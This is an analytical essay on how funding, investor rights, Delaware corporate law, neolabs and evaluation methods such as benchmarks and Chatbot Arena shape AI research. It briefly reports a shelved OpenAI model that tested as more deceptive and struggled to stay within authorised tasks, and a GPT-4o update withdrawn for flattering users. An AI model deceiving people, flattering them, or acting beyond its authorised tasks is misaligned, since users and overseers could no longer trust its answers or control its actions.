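Money has always bought ideas indirectly, through salaries. It may now buy them more directly, because AI agents can write code and run experiments. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one worked by people in the research organisation.

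A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the typical figure at $2,400 a day per researcher. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, so EleutherAI's whole annual budget would have paid for about five researchers' agents. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but an outside laboratory would have to pay nearly the full price.

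So far, money seems to be buying research labour more than research ideas. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the work on the code that runs finished models. In its September report, OpenAI said that people still chose the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning.

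Faster labour also makes compute scarcer. Suppose a project needs 60 hours of a researcher's work and 40 hours of waiting for training runs. If agents do the researcher's work ten times faster, the project takes 46 hours, 40 of them spent waiting for training runs. The whole project is only about twice as fast. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other delays.

### Has research already sped up?

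*Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, measured before reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries about how to train models could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

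METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If AI agents caused the change, spending on agents had become a new way to buy progress.

But gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the timing in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this first stage of training, and that when it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a store of unused computing capacity all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

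A rough calculation supports this explanation. On the curve that OpenAI published in 2020, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take (0.91 ÷ 0.76)^20, or about 37, times as much compute. Spread over the three and a half years since GPT-4, that is slightly less than a threefold increase each year. OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Growth in spending could therefore account for the whole fall, but not for why it happened so suddenly. The 2020 curve came from different models and text, so this calculation tests only whether the explanation is plausible.

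Loss also doesn't measure a large part of progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of o3's reinforcement learning. That kind of training also helped later models pass Chollet's ARC tests. It was an idea that made models more capable without lowering their loss in the first stage of training, though using it at scale has since become expensive too.

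Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets a METR investigation as showing that AI had already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist disagrees, noting in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much and OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's later doubling might have the same cause. METR's investigators had access to Anthropic's internal information, which gives their view some extra weight, but OpenAI's case shows that one good idea about training can produce a similar jump.

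### What would settle the matter

Companies could answer much of the question by training models with the methods of 2018, 2022 and 2026, each at several budgets. If the newest methods helped almost as much at small budgets as at large ones, ideas would explain most of the progress, and universities could hope to find more of them cheaply. If the advantage grew steeply with the budget, Gundlach and colleagues would be right. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress. He suspects that the dependence on scale matters less for the improvements companies measure every few months than for a comparison across a decade.

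Laboratories could also publish the ideas they rejected. They could list a few hundred methods with the result of each in a small test, then retest a sample of the rejected ones at large scale. This would show how often small tests lead laboratories to reject methods that work at large scale. Nobody outside the companies can do this now, because the large tests cost too much and the companies keep the results private.

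A company could test whether money buys ideas directly by randomly assigning its research teams to three groups for six months. One group would get more agents, another more GPUs, and the third more freedom to choose its own projects, all at the same cost. Independent researchers could then judge the resulting methods by how much compute they saved in a full-sized training run.

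## Do investors' rights and deadlines pull laboratories from research to products?

A company with plenty of compute and good ideas may still neglect long-term research because its investors want products sooner. American corporate law does not require directors to maximise short-term profit, though people often assume it does, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted rules that give their directors more freedom than usual. Investors have more influence through money than through the law, because a company that will soon need another funding round has to show them something they will pay for.

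### What directors owe investors

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. Each company's directors owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and not put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide.

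Under the "business judgment rule", courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on good information and in what they believed to be the company's interest, so judges seldom second-guess their decisions. A stockholder who sues over a research budget has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally. Showing that the research lost money is not enough. The board of an ordinary company could therefore spend heavily for ten years on an unproven kind of AI if it honestly expected the company to benefit.

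The Delaware Supreme Court has also held that directors may keep to a long-term plan even if stockholders would make more by selling at once. In 1989 the publisher Time was about to combine with Warner Communications when Paramount offered Time's stockholders far more than the market price of their shares. Time's directors refused the offer and went ahead with Warner, and the court allowed it.

Directors lose much of this freedom when they decide to sell control of the company. In the *Revlon* case of 1986, the same court ruled that they must then seek the best price reasonably available. The directors of an AI laboratory could not take a lower bid just because the bidder promised to protect basic research. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He says Musk offered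 so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The Time decision suggests that a board with a convincing long-term plan would have had more freedom to refuse.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is the case people cite most often to show that a company must pursue profit. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, charged for very few advertisements. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned about 72% of the shares, and eBay owned the rest. The two men adopted a plan that would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares, and said the plan protected Craigslist's culture of public service. The court struck the plan down because the directors of a for-profit company cannot use that reason to justify preventing it from ever being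 run for its stockholders' benefit. But the court did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements. A laboratory's directors can therefore be very patient, but should be able to explain how stockholders might eventually gain.

The *Trados* case is closer to that of a venture-backed laboratory. Trados made translation software, and its venture investors held preferred shares that entitled them to the first $57.9 million from any sale. Those investors held several seats on the board, which sold the company for $60 million in 2005. Managers received $7.8 million in bonuses, the preferred stockholders received $52.2 million, and the common stockholders, who are paid last, received nothing.

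Investors with rights like these have a reason to prefer a quick, moderate sale to a long gamble, because they bear most of the loss if the company's value falls but share the gain if it rises. A common stockholder sued over one company's sale, and in 2013 the judge found that the directors had not treated the common stockholders fairly. The directors still won, because the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale. The judge also wrote that directors should aim for long-term value, since common stockholders have no right to take their money out. Venture investors can push for an early sale, but directors who go along with them face a legal risk.

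Fiduciary duty can even slow a product down. Gadinis (2026) explains in lecture slides that the duty of loyalty includes monitoring risks that are "mission-critical" to the business. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell to sue directors who had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. Gadinis argues that court verdicts against AI products will make the safety of those products mission-critical too.

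### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that managers of an ordinary company can give up some profit for the public good if they do it modestly, subtly or occasionally. In a public benefit corporation, they can do it openly, on a large scale and for years. For example, a board could announce that it would spend a fifth of the company's revenue on research it never expected to sell.

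The law does not oblige the board to do this, and the public cannot sue if it doesn't. Under Delaware's statute, the public purpose gives directors no duty to outsiders. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders would need the full 2%, worth $25 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion.

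Even a stockholder who can sue will probably lose. The directors have met their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that some sensible person would approve. A stockholder who sues because they think a laboratory spends too little on basic research is therefore about as likely to lose as one who thinks it spends too much.

Anthropic has acknowledged this weakness, writing that the public benefit corporation form allows directors to balance public and private interests but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to serve it. There is also little precedent. According to ABC News, the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than the leading AI companies.

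### OpenAI's restructuring

Before 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit board had almost complete legal freedom to ignore investors but found this freedom hard to use. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, apparently in part because of concerns about safety. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors led by Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return. The board gave in within a week. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui pointed out that the employees all had an interest in the for-profit company. Some of the pressure to put the business first therefore came from researchers and engineers rather than from fiduciary duty.

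In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Investors disliked the cap on their returns, and SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing it, according to Fried and Reiter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, insisted that the nonprofit stay in charge. OpenAI announced the final arrangement on 28 October 2025. It removed the cap and kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

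The Foundation owns 26% of the company but appoints every director. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and current and former employees own 47%. Holders of two thirds of the shares the Foundation doesn't own can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, but the Foundation then chooses the replacements.

OpenAI's charter also has an unusual rule that directors deciding safety and security matters must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. But a choice between ten years of basic research and a better chatbot is usually not a safety matter, so the directors must balance the mission against profit and can lawfully choose either project.

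Removing the cap on returns may have made OpenAI's investors more patient. The old cap limited the first investors to a hundredfold return, so a 1% chance of a thousandfold return was worth no more to them than a 1% chance of a hundredfold one. Without the cap, the chance of a thousandfold return is worth ten times as much. Investors now have more reason to fund a long attempt at AGI, as well as the next subscription product.

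Fried and Reiter doubt that boards like the Foundation's will work well in the long run. They draw a comparison with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would stop sales by its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2023 board failed in a similar way, since Altman stayed and several researchers worried about safety left. They also argue that restraint at one or two AI companies will achieve little if competitors take the opportunities those companies give up.

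Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning OpenAI from a charity into a business without his knowledge (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He asked a court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion (Ruwitch, 2026).

After a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but on 18 May 2026 the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that the jury did not reject his argument on its merits. The court therefore did not decide whether a charity's founders may turn to investors in this way, but OpenAI kept its investors and its structure.

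### A release that OpenAI put off

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

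The timing makes this a fairly good test of investors' power over a release, because OpenAI was about to ask them for $30 billion and a new model would have helped. OpenAI still accepted the delay, which turned out to be short. But customers do not want a model that deceives them, so the delay may have been good for business as well as for safety. The case is also weak evidence about ten-year research, because OpenAI had already paid for the model and only had to decide when to sell it.

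### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic's founders chose the company's structure before they took most of their investors' money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design that structure, describes a public benefit corporation with a special class of shares held by a trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic added other classes of shares when it went public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them.

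| Class of share | Who holds it | What holders can vote on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Ordinary matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
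| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

Public shareholders therefore cannot elect a majority of the board, and the founders can outvote them on every ordinary matter. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors about these limits. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic spends too much on research can do little except sell the shares.

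The trust's power has limits. Before the listing, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of stockholders end the trust's role. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he expected trustees to back off before investors used the switch. He also warned that having to win over the trust as well as investors could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Mowshowitz (2026) read the listing documents and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's patience therefore depends mostly on its seven founders and their employees, much as DeepMind's depended on Google's executives.

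Outsiders would find it hard to force the company to honour the trust, because very few investors could afford the stake needed to sue. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit.

Anthropic also warned its new shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 of the S-1 filing's roughly 300 pages. According to Sharma, Anthropic told investors that its assessments might lead it to delay or withhold a model. Warnings like these give directors a good defence if a shareholder later complains about lost sales.

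Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for shares in a company with such duties. If they did, the listing was still the biggest on record. Any discount cannot be measured, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for under an ordinary charter.

The same documents contain a commercial reason for research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Shareholders who accept that argument should want more of this research, though they may be less keen on research that does not improve Claude.

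Contracts for computing may put more pressure on Anthropic than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz found that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but had promised to spend about $800 billion on compute. Paying that evenly over ten years would take about $20 billion every 90 days, more than its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Its cash could cover these payments for more than a year and a half, so it can afford to delay one model, but not to stop selling products and concentrate on research for a decade. Sharma recommends that every AI company's finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before each launch, because a right to pause is of little use if the company can't afford the delay.

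### How deadlines change the choice

Investors can favour products over research even if they never vote or sue, simply because they value early money more than late money. An investor who wants a yearly return of r will pay the following for a project that has a chance p of earning X after t years:

value = pX / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a laboratory can afford only one of two projects. Project A is a product that will certainly earn $60 million in two years. Project B is a research programme that has a 20% chance of earning $1,000 million in eight years and otherwise earns nothing. On average, B earns $200 million, more than three times as much as A. The table shows what each is worth today, in millions of dollars, to an impatient investor and a patient one.

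| Yearly return the investor wants | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5 | 24.5 |
| 5% | 54.4 | 135 |

The two investors agree on all the facts, but only the patient one chooses the research over the product. The two projects are worth the same at a rate of about 22%. Venture capitalists often aim for higher returns than that, but part of their target allows for companies that fail. The calculation for B already includes an 80% chance of failure, so the 30% row probably exaggerates their impatience. A ten-year fund would also have to invest in B within the fund's first two years to hold it to the finish.

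The usual reply is that investors who want quick returns can still fund an eight-year project, because they can sell their shares before any product exists. Suppose a venture fund backs Project B and sells it after three years to an investor who wants only 5% a year. With five years left, the buyer would pay 200 / 1.05^5, or about $157 million. Even discounted at 30% a year, the sale is worth $71 million to the fund today, twice as much as Project A.

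But the sale helps only if the buyer is more patient than the fund. A buyer who also wanted 30% would pay so little that B would again be worth $24.5 million at the start. The buyer must also believe in the research. If buyers put B's chance of success below about 10%, the fund would do better with Project A. A laboratory that depends on such a sale has a strong reason to spend time on demonstrations that impress the next investor, even if they are not the best way to make progress.

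### Inventors after a stock market listing

Listing on a stock exchange lets investors sell their shares whenever they like, so in theory it should make long projects easier to finance. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) tested how listing affects research in practice. It studied American companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003, and compared those that went ahead with those that withdrew. Simply comparing listed companies with private ones would be misleading, because companies choose when to list and may do so just after a breakthrough.

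Companies that withdraw could still be weaker than those that list, so he compared companies by how the stock market moved after they applied. Companies were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index fell in the two months after their application. A short-term fall in the whole market should have little to do with the quality of one company's research over the next five years, so any lasting difference between companies that applied before a fall and those that applied before a rise is probably due to the listing.

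Listed companies produced about as many patents as they would have as private companies, but the patents were less novel, and other inventors cited them roughly 40% less. Inventors were more likely to leave after a listing, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more patents through takeovers.

This is strong evidence that going public changes how companies innovate, but weaker evidence that it slows a whole field. The inventors who left could continue their work elsewhere, and the companies that sold their patents may have done the research only because they hoped for a buyer. The companies in the study were also much smaller than Anthropic, and patents are a poor measure of AI research.

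Bernstein found that the decline was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. This suggests that managers avoid risky research partly because they fear for their jobs. Anthropic's founders have much less to fear, since they hold 50.1% of the votes and outside shareholders cannot vote them out. If Bernstein is right about the cause, this control should protect long-term research better than the company's public purpose does, though it cannot stop newly rich employees from leaving.

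### Researchers who left over products

Some researchers have left private laboratories because they thought products were taking priority. Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI that studied how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by the time the team began. Leike then joined Anthropic, another investor-funded company, so he evidently did not think investor funding made such work impossible.

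Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. The Financial Times reported soon after that OpenAI was prioritizing ChatGPT over longer-term work, and that researchers outside its main language-model work had trouble getting compute. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, disagreed and said long-term research still used most of the company's compute.

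An outside estimate gives Chen some support. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for customers. But many of those experiments were presumably meant to improve the next ChatGPT. OpenAI could spend most of its compute on research and still leave very little for the ideas outside language models that Tworek and Yann LeCun wanted to pursue.

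### Laboratories that promise to wait

Many researchers who leave their laboratories now start neolabs, companies that investors fund to do AI research before they have a product or much revenue. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 of them in a report that Sina Tech published in Chinese as *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Investors had put $94.3 billion into them since 2024, and only 16 had disclosed any revenue.

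Safe Superintelligence has made the firmest promise not to rush products to market. Ilya Sutskever started it in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, planning to build only a safe superintelligence. He and his co-founders said that their business model would keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion, far more than Goertzel had wanted for Webmind, and investors valued it at $32 billion even though it had no product.

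In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever argued that $3 billion funds more research than it seems to, because larger laboratories use much of their compute to serve customers and much of their staff to build product features. He said this makes the gap in compute for pure research smaller than the gap in total spending. However, he said that his company might release something before it reached superintelligence, because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. The company has published no major result that outsiders can use to judge its progress, but this is only weak evidence that its approach is failing, since it may be keeping its results secret.

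Thinking Machines Lab turned to products sooner. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started it in early 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer at a $12 billion valuation, before it had released anything. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt open-weight models. According to Leonis, the company tried to raise money at a $50 billion valuation in late 2025 but did not complete the round. By January 2026 several of its founders had left for Meta or OpenAI. Early funding without a product did not guarantee that later investors would pay more or that staff would stay.

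Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave outside guardians the power to overrule investors. Instead, both chose investors who accept a long wait. This may be enough while money is plentiful, but it gives researchers little protection if those investors change their minds.

Newer neolabs vary widely in how soon they expect to sell something. Two former Anthropic researchers raised $200 million for Mirendil in June 2026, at a $1 billion valuation and with no product (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). They want to build AI that can do an AI researcher's job and sell it to organisations such as university biology laboratories. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, is already building systems for corporate customers. Someone at the customer's company approves every change Noeri's AI makes (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for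 self-improving AI*).

Leonis sorted the 119 neolabs into four groups by how much it costs to test their ideas and how quickly a success could earn money. It named each group for the kind of funder that suits it.

| Group | Cost of testing ideas | Time from success to revenue | Neolabs | Share of money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | High | Long | 60 | 60% |
| Strategic | High | Short | 24 | 30% |
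| Venture | Low | Short | 26 | 8% |
| Grant | Low | Long | 9 | 2% |

About 62% of the money, or $58 billion, has gone to neolabs that Leonis expects to take a long time to earn revenue. This is the best evidence that investors will fund work that is far from becoming a product. But Leonis doubts that ordinary venture funds are the right owners for most of this work. In its example, a superintelligence laboratory is worth $32 billion and needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If the laboratory were eventually worth $100 billion, someone who invested today would earn about 2.5 times their stake. At the same final value, investors in a laboratory worth $1 billion that needed only $300 million more would earn about 87 times their money.

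Governments, rich individuals and large companies can accept the lower return because they also have other goals. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in 34 of the 119 neolabs, more than any venture capital firm does, and benefits when they need its chips. Leonis is a venture capital firm, so it has an interest in telling other funds where to invest, but its arithmetic does not depend on that interest.

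Investors in a neolab also have some protection if the research fails, because a larger company may want the staff. Amazon hired much of the team at Adept, a neolab David Luan co-founded after leaving Google, and Microsoft did the same at Inflection. This makes it safer to back researchers with an unusual idea, but some of them end up back in a large company, working on its products.

A patient investor's greatest difficulty is knowing whether to keep waiting. Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they can sell anything, but they have to test a new drug in stages. Phase I trials mainly test whether it is safe, phase II trials look for signs that it works, and phase III trials compare it with existing treatment in many more patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve it. Investors can revalue the company after each stage, using results they can compare with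 those of other drugs.

Neolabs have no such stages. Leonis found that investors rely on the founders' careers, the researchers who have joined, contracts for compute, and tests the company shows them privately. They also treat the rising price of a neolab's shares as a reason to pay more. Mistral, a French developer, and Skild, which builds AI for robots, are each valued at $14 billion, although Mistral has about $400 million in annual revenue and Skild has $30 million. Either valuation could be right. In the earlier example, the first investors gained from backing Project B only if a later buyer put its chance of success at 10% or more. A neolab's managers have no trial result to show that the chance is 10% rather than 2%.

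## Who tests the work: customers, peers or benchmarks?

Investors in a neolab need a way to tell whether its research is working, and they have no equivalent of a drug trial. Each funding route relies on a different test. Researchers tend to work towards whichever test decides their funding, so a poor test can misdirect a laboratory's research.

| Who tests | What they look for | How soon they know | How developers can game the test | What it misses about general intelligence |
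|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Whether the system is worth its price | Days to months | Flatter users, or sell below cost | Abilities that nobody pays for yet |
| Peers | Novelty and soundness | Months for a review, years for citations | Compare a new method with weak rivals | Whether a method works outside the experiment |
| Users of open projects | Whether the code runs and the results repeat | Hours for a simple fault | Release too little for a full check | Abilities that need more compute than the users own |
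| Governments | Whether the system meets a specification or is dangerous | Days to years | Build for the demonstration | Anything outside the specification |

### What customers teach a laboratory

A company can't fool its customers for long. A law firm, for example, will cancel software that proves useless. But a company can attract customers by charging less than the service costs to provide, and investors' money may let it do this for years. Customers also pay for help with the work they have now. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they left out government and real estate to focus on the fields where the best models are most valuable. That rule makes sense for a buyer, but a laboratory that followed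 it would have little reason to study an ability with no market.

Customers supply data as well as money. They make requests that no researcher would have thought of, mark answers as good or bad, and complain when something breaks. The developer can turn this into training examples and new tests. In 2022 OpenAI took requests that customers had sent to GPT-3, paid people to write and rank answers, and trained new models on the results. Evaluators preferred the answers of one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The customers' requests and the paid work both contributed, so we can't tell how much the requests helped.

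In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) better isolated the effect of user data. They trained several versions of a model on the same budget, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but only slightly improved its performance on other tasks. This suggests that user data mainly makes a model better at what those users ask for, though the experiment covered only one kind of data and a small model.

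Ratings from users can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users had gone well and had not revealed the problem.

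### Peers, outsiders and officials

However, experts often disagree. In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Reviewers also seldom rerun the experiments. Peer review is slow by the standards of AI, too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared online in April 2025, but NeurIPS did not present it until December. Most researchers now post their papers before review, so others can use the results months earlier, but before reviewers have checked them.

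Outsiders can be quicker when they have the materials. Reiter (2025), a blog post on how developers game good leaderboards, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. His scores were much lower than those OpenAI had reported, because OpenAI had used a different set-up. Reiter accepts that the set-up was perhaps defensible, but thinks it made comparison with other models meaningless. Cuadron could check the score without seeing inside o1, but he could not have checked how OpenAI trained it. Most developers now withhold their training code.

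A government can write a test that forces rival groups to compare their methods. From the late 1980s, DARPA had its speech researchers run their programs on the same recordings, and a government standards laboratory counted the words each program got wrong. Researchers could see within one round which methods worked, and everyone could copy them. But developers can tailor their systems to the test, as DARPA's contractors did for the driverless vehicle's public demonstrations.

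Officials now test frontier models mainly for danger. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, sometimes before its release. These tests are useful for assessing risk, but they are a poor measure of research progress because a model can pass by being too weak to be dangerous.

The state can also act quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Louie's *TAI #209* reports that the Commerce Department issued an unpublished order three days later. By Anthropic's account, the order barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone and restored it on 1 July. No customer or reviewer could have stopped a product so fast, but other laboratories could not read the order to learn what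 to do differently.

### Who writes the benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer can run one in hours and compare its score with rivals' scores, so laboratories use benchmarks to steer research and to advertise. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

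Universities and nonprofits created many of the benchmarks that companies use in their advertising. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong led the original OSWorld, a Princeton group wrote SWE-bench, and a Berkeley student led the work on MMLU, for years the standard test of a language model's general knowledge. Companies have little reason to pay for a test that everybody can use, as Arrow would have expected, and they have trouble persuading people to trust a test they wrote themselves.

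Companies still fund some of these tests. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI disclosed the arrangement only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not verify that it hadn't.

Benchmark quality is another difficulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks that autumn. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

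### Chatbot Arena

Two Berkeley researchers started Chatbot Arena in 2023 to replace fixed questions with the public's own. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like those of chess players. If one model is d points ahead of another, the chance that it wins a vote is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points on Chatbot Arena means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%. The votes cost little to collect, and they were based on new prompts, whose answers were hard for models to memorise in advance. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores.

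Singh and colleagues examined two million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 among 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could enter several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta entered 27 unnamed versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google entered ten between January and March 2025, and the study found none from academic laboratories.

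Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. On average, the highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is about two standard deviations above the mean. Meta would therefore gain about 20 points if the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, and about 100 points if it were 50. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

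Their experiments on the real site are more convincing. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena's operators disputed much of this. They said that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that their own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. They also said that any developer could test privately, that they had published this policy in March 2024, and that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. Most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, and Arena's operators said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year.

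Both sides are partly right. The identical copies probably differed only by luck, but a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that luck. New votes remove this benefit, and Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. But new votes do not remove the advantage of choosing the version that voters like best. Arena considers this choice good because it helps developers find their best model. That is true only if the voters' favourite is also better at other work, and the training experiment with ArenaHard gives some reason to doubt that it is.

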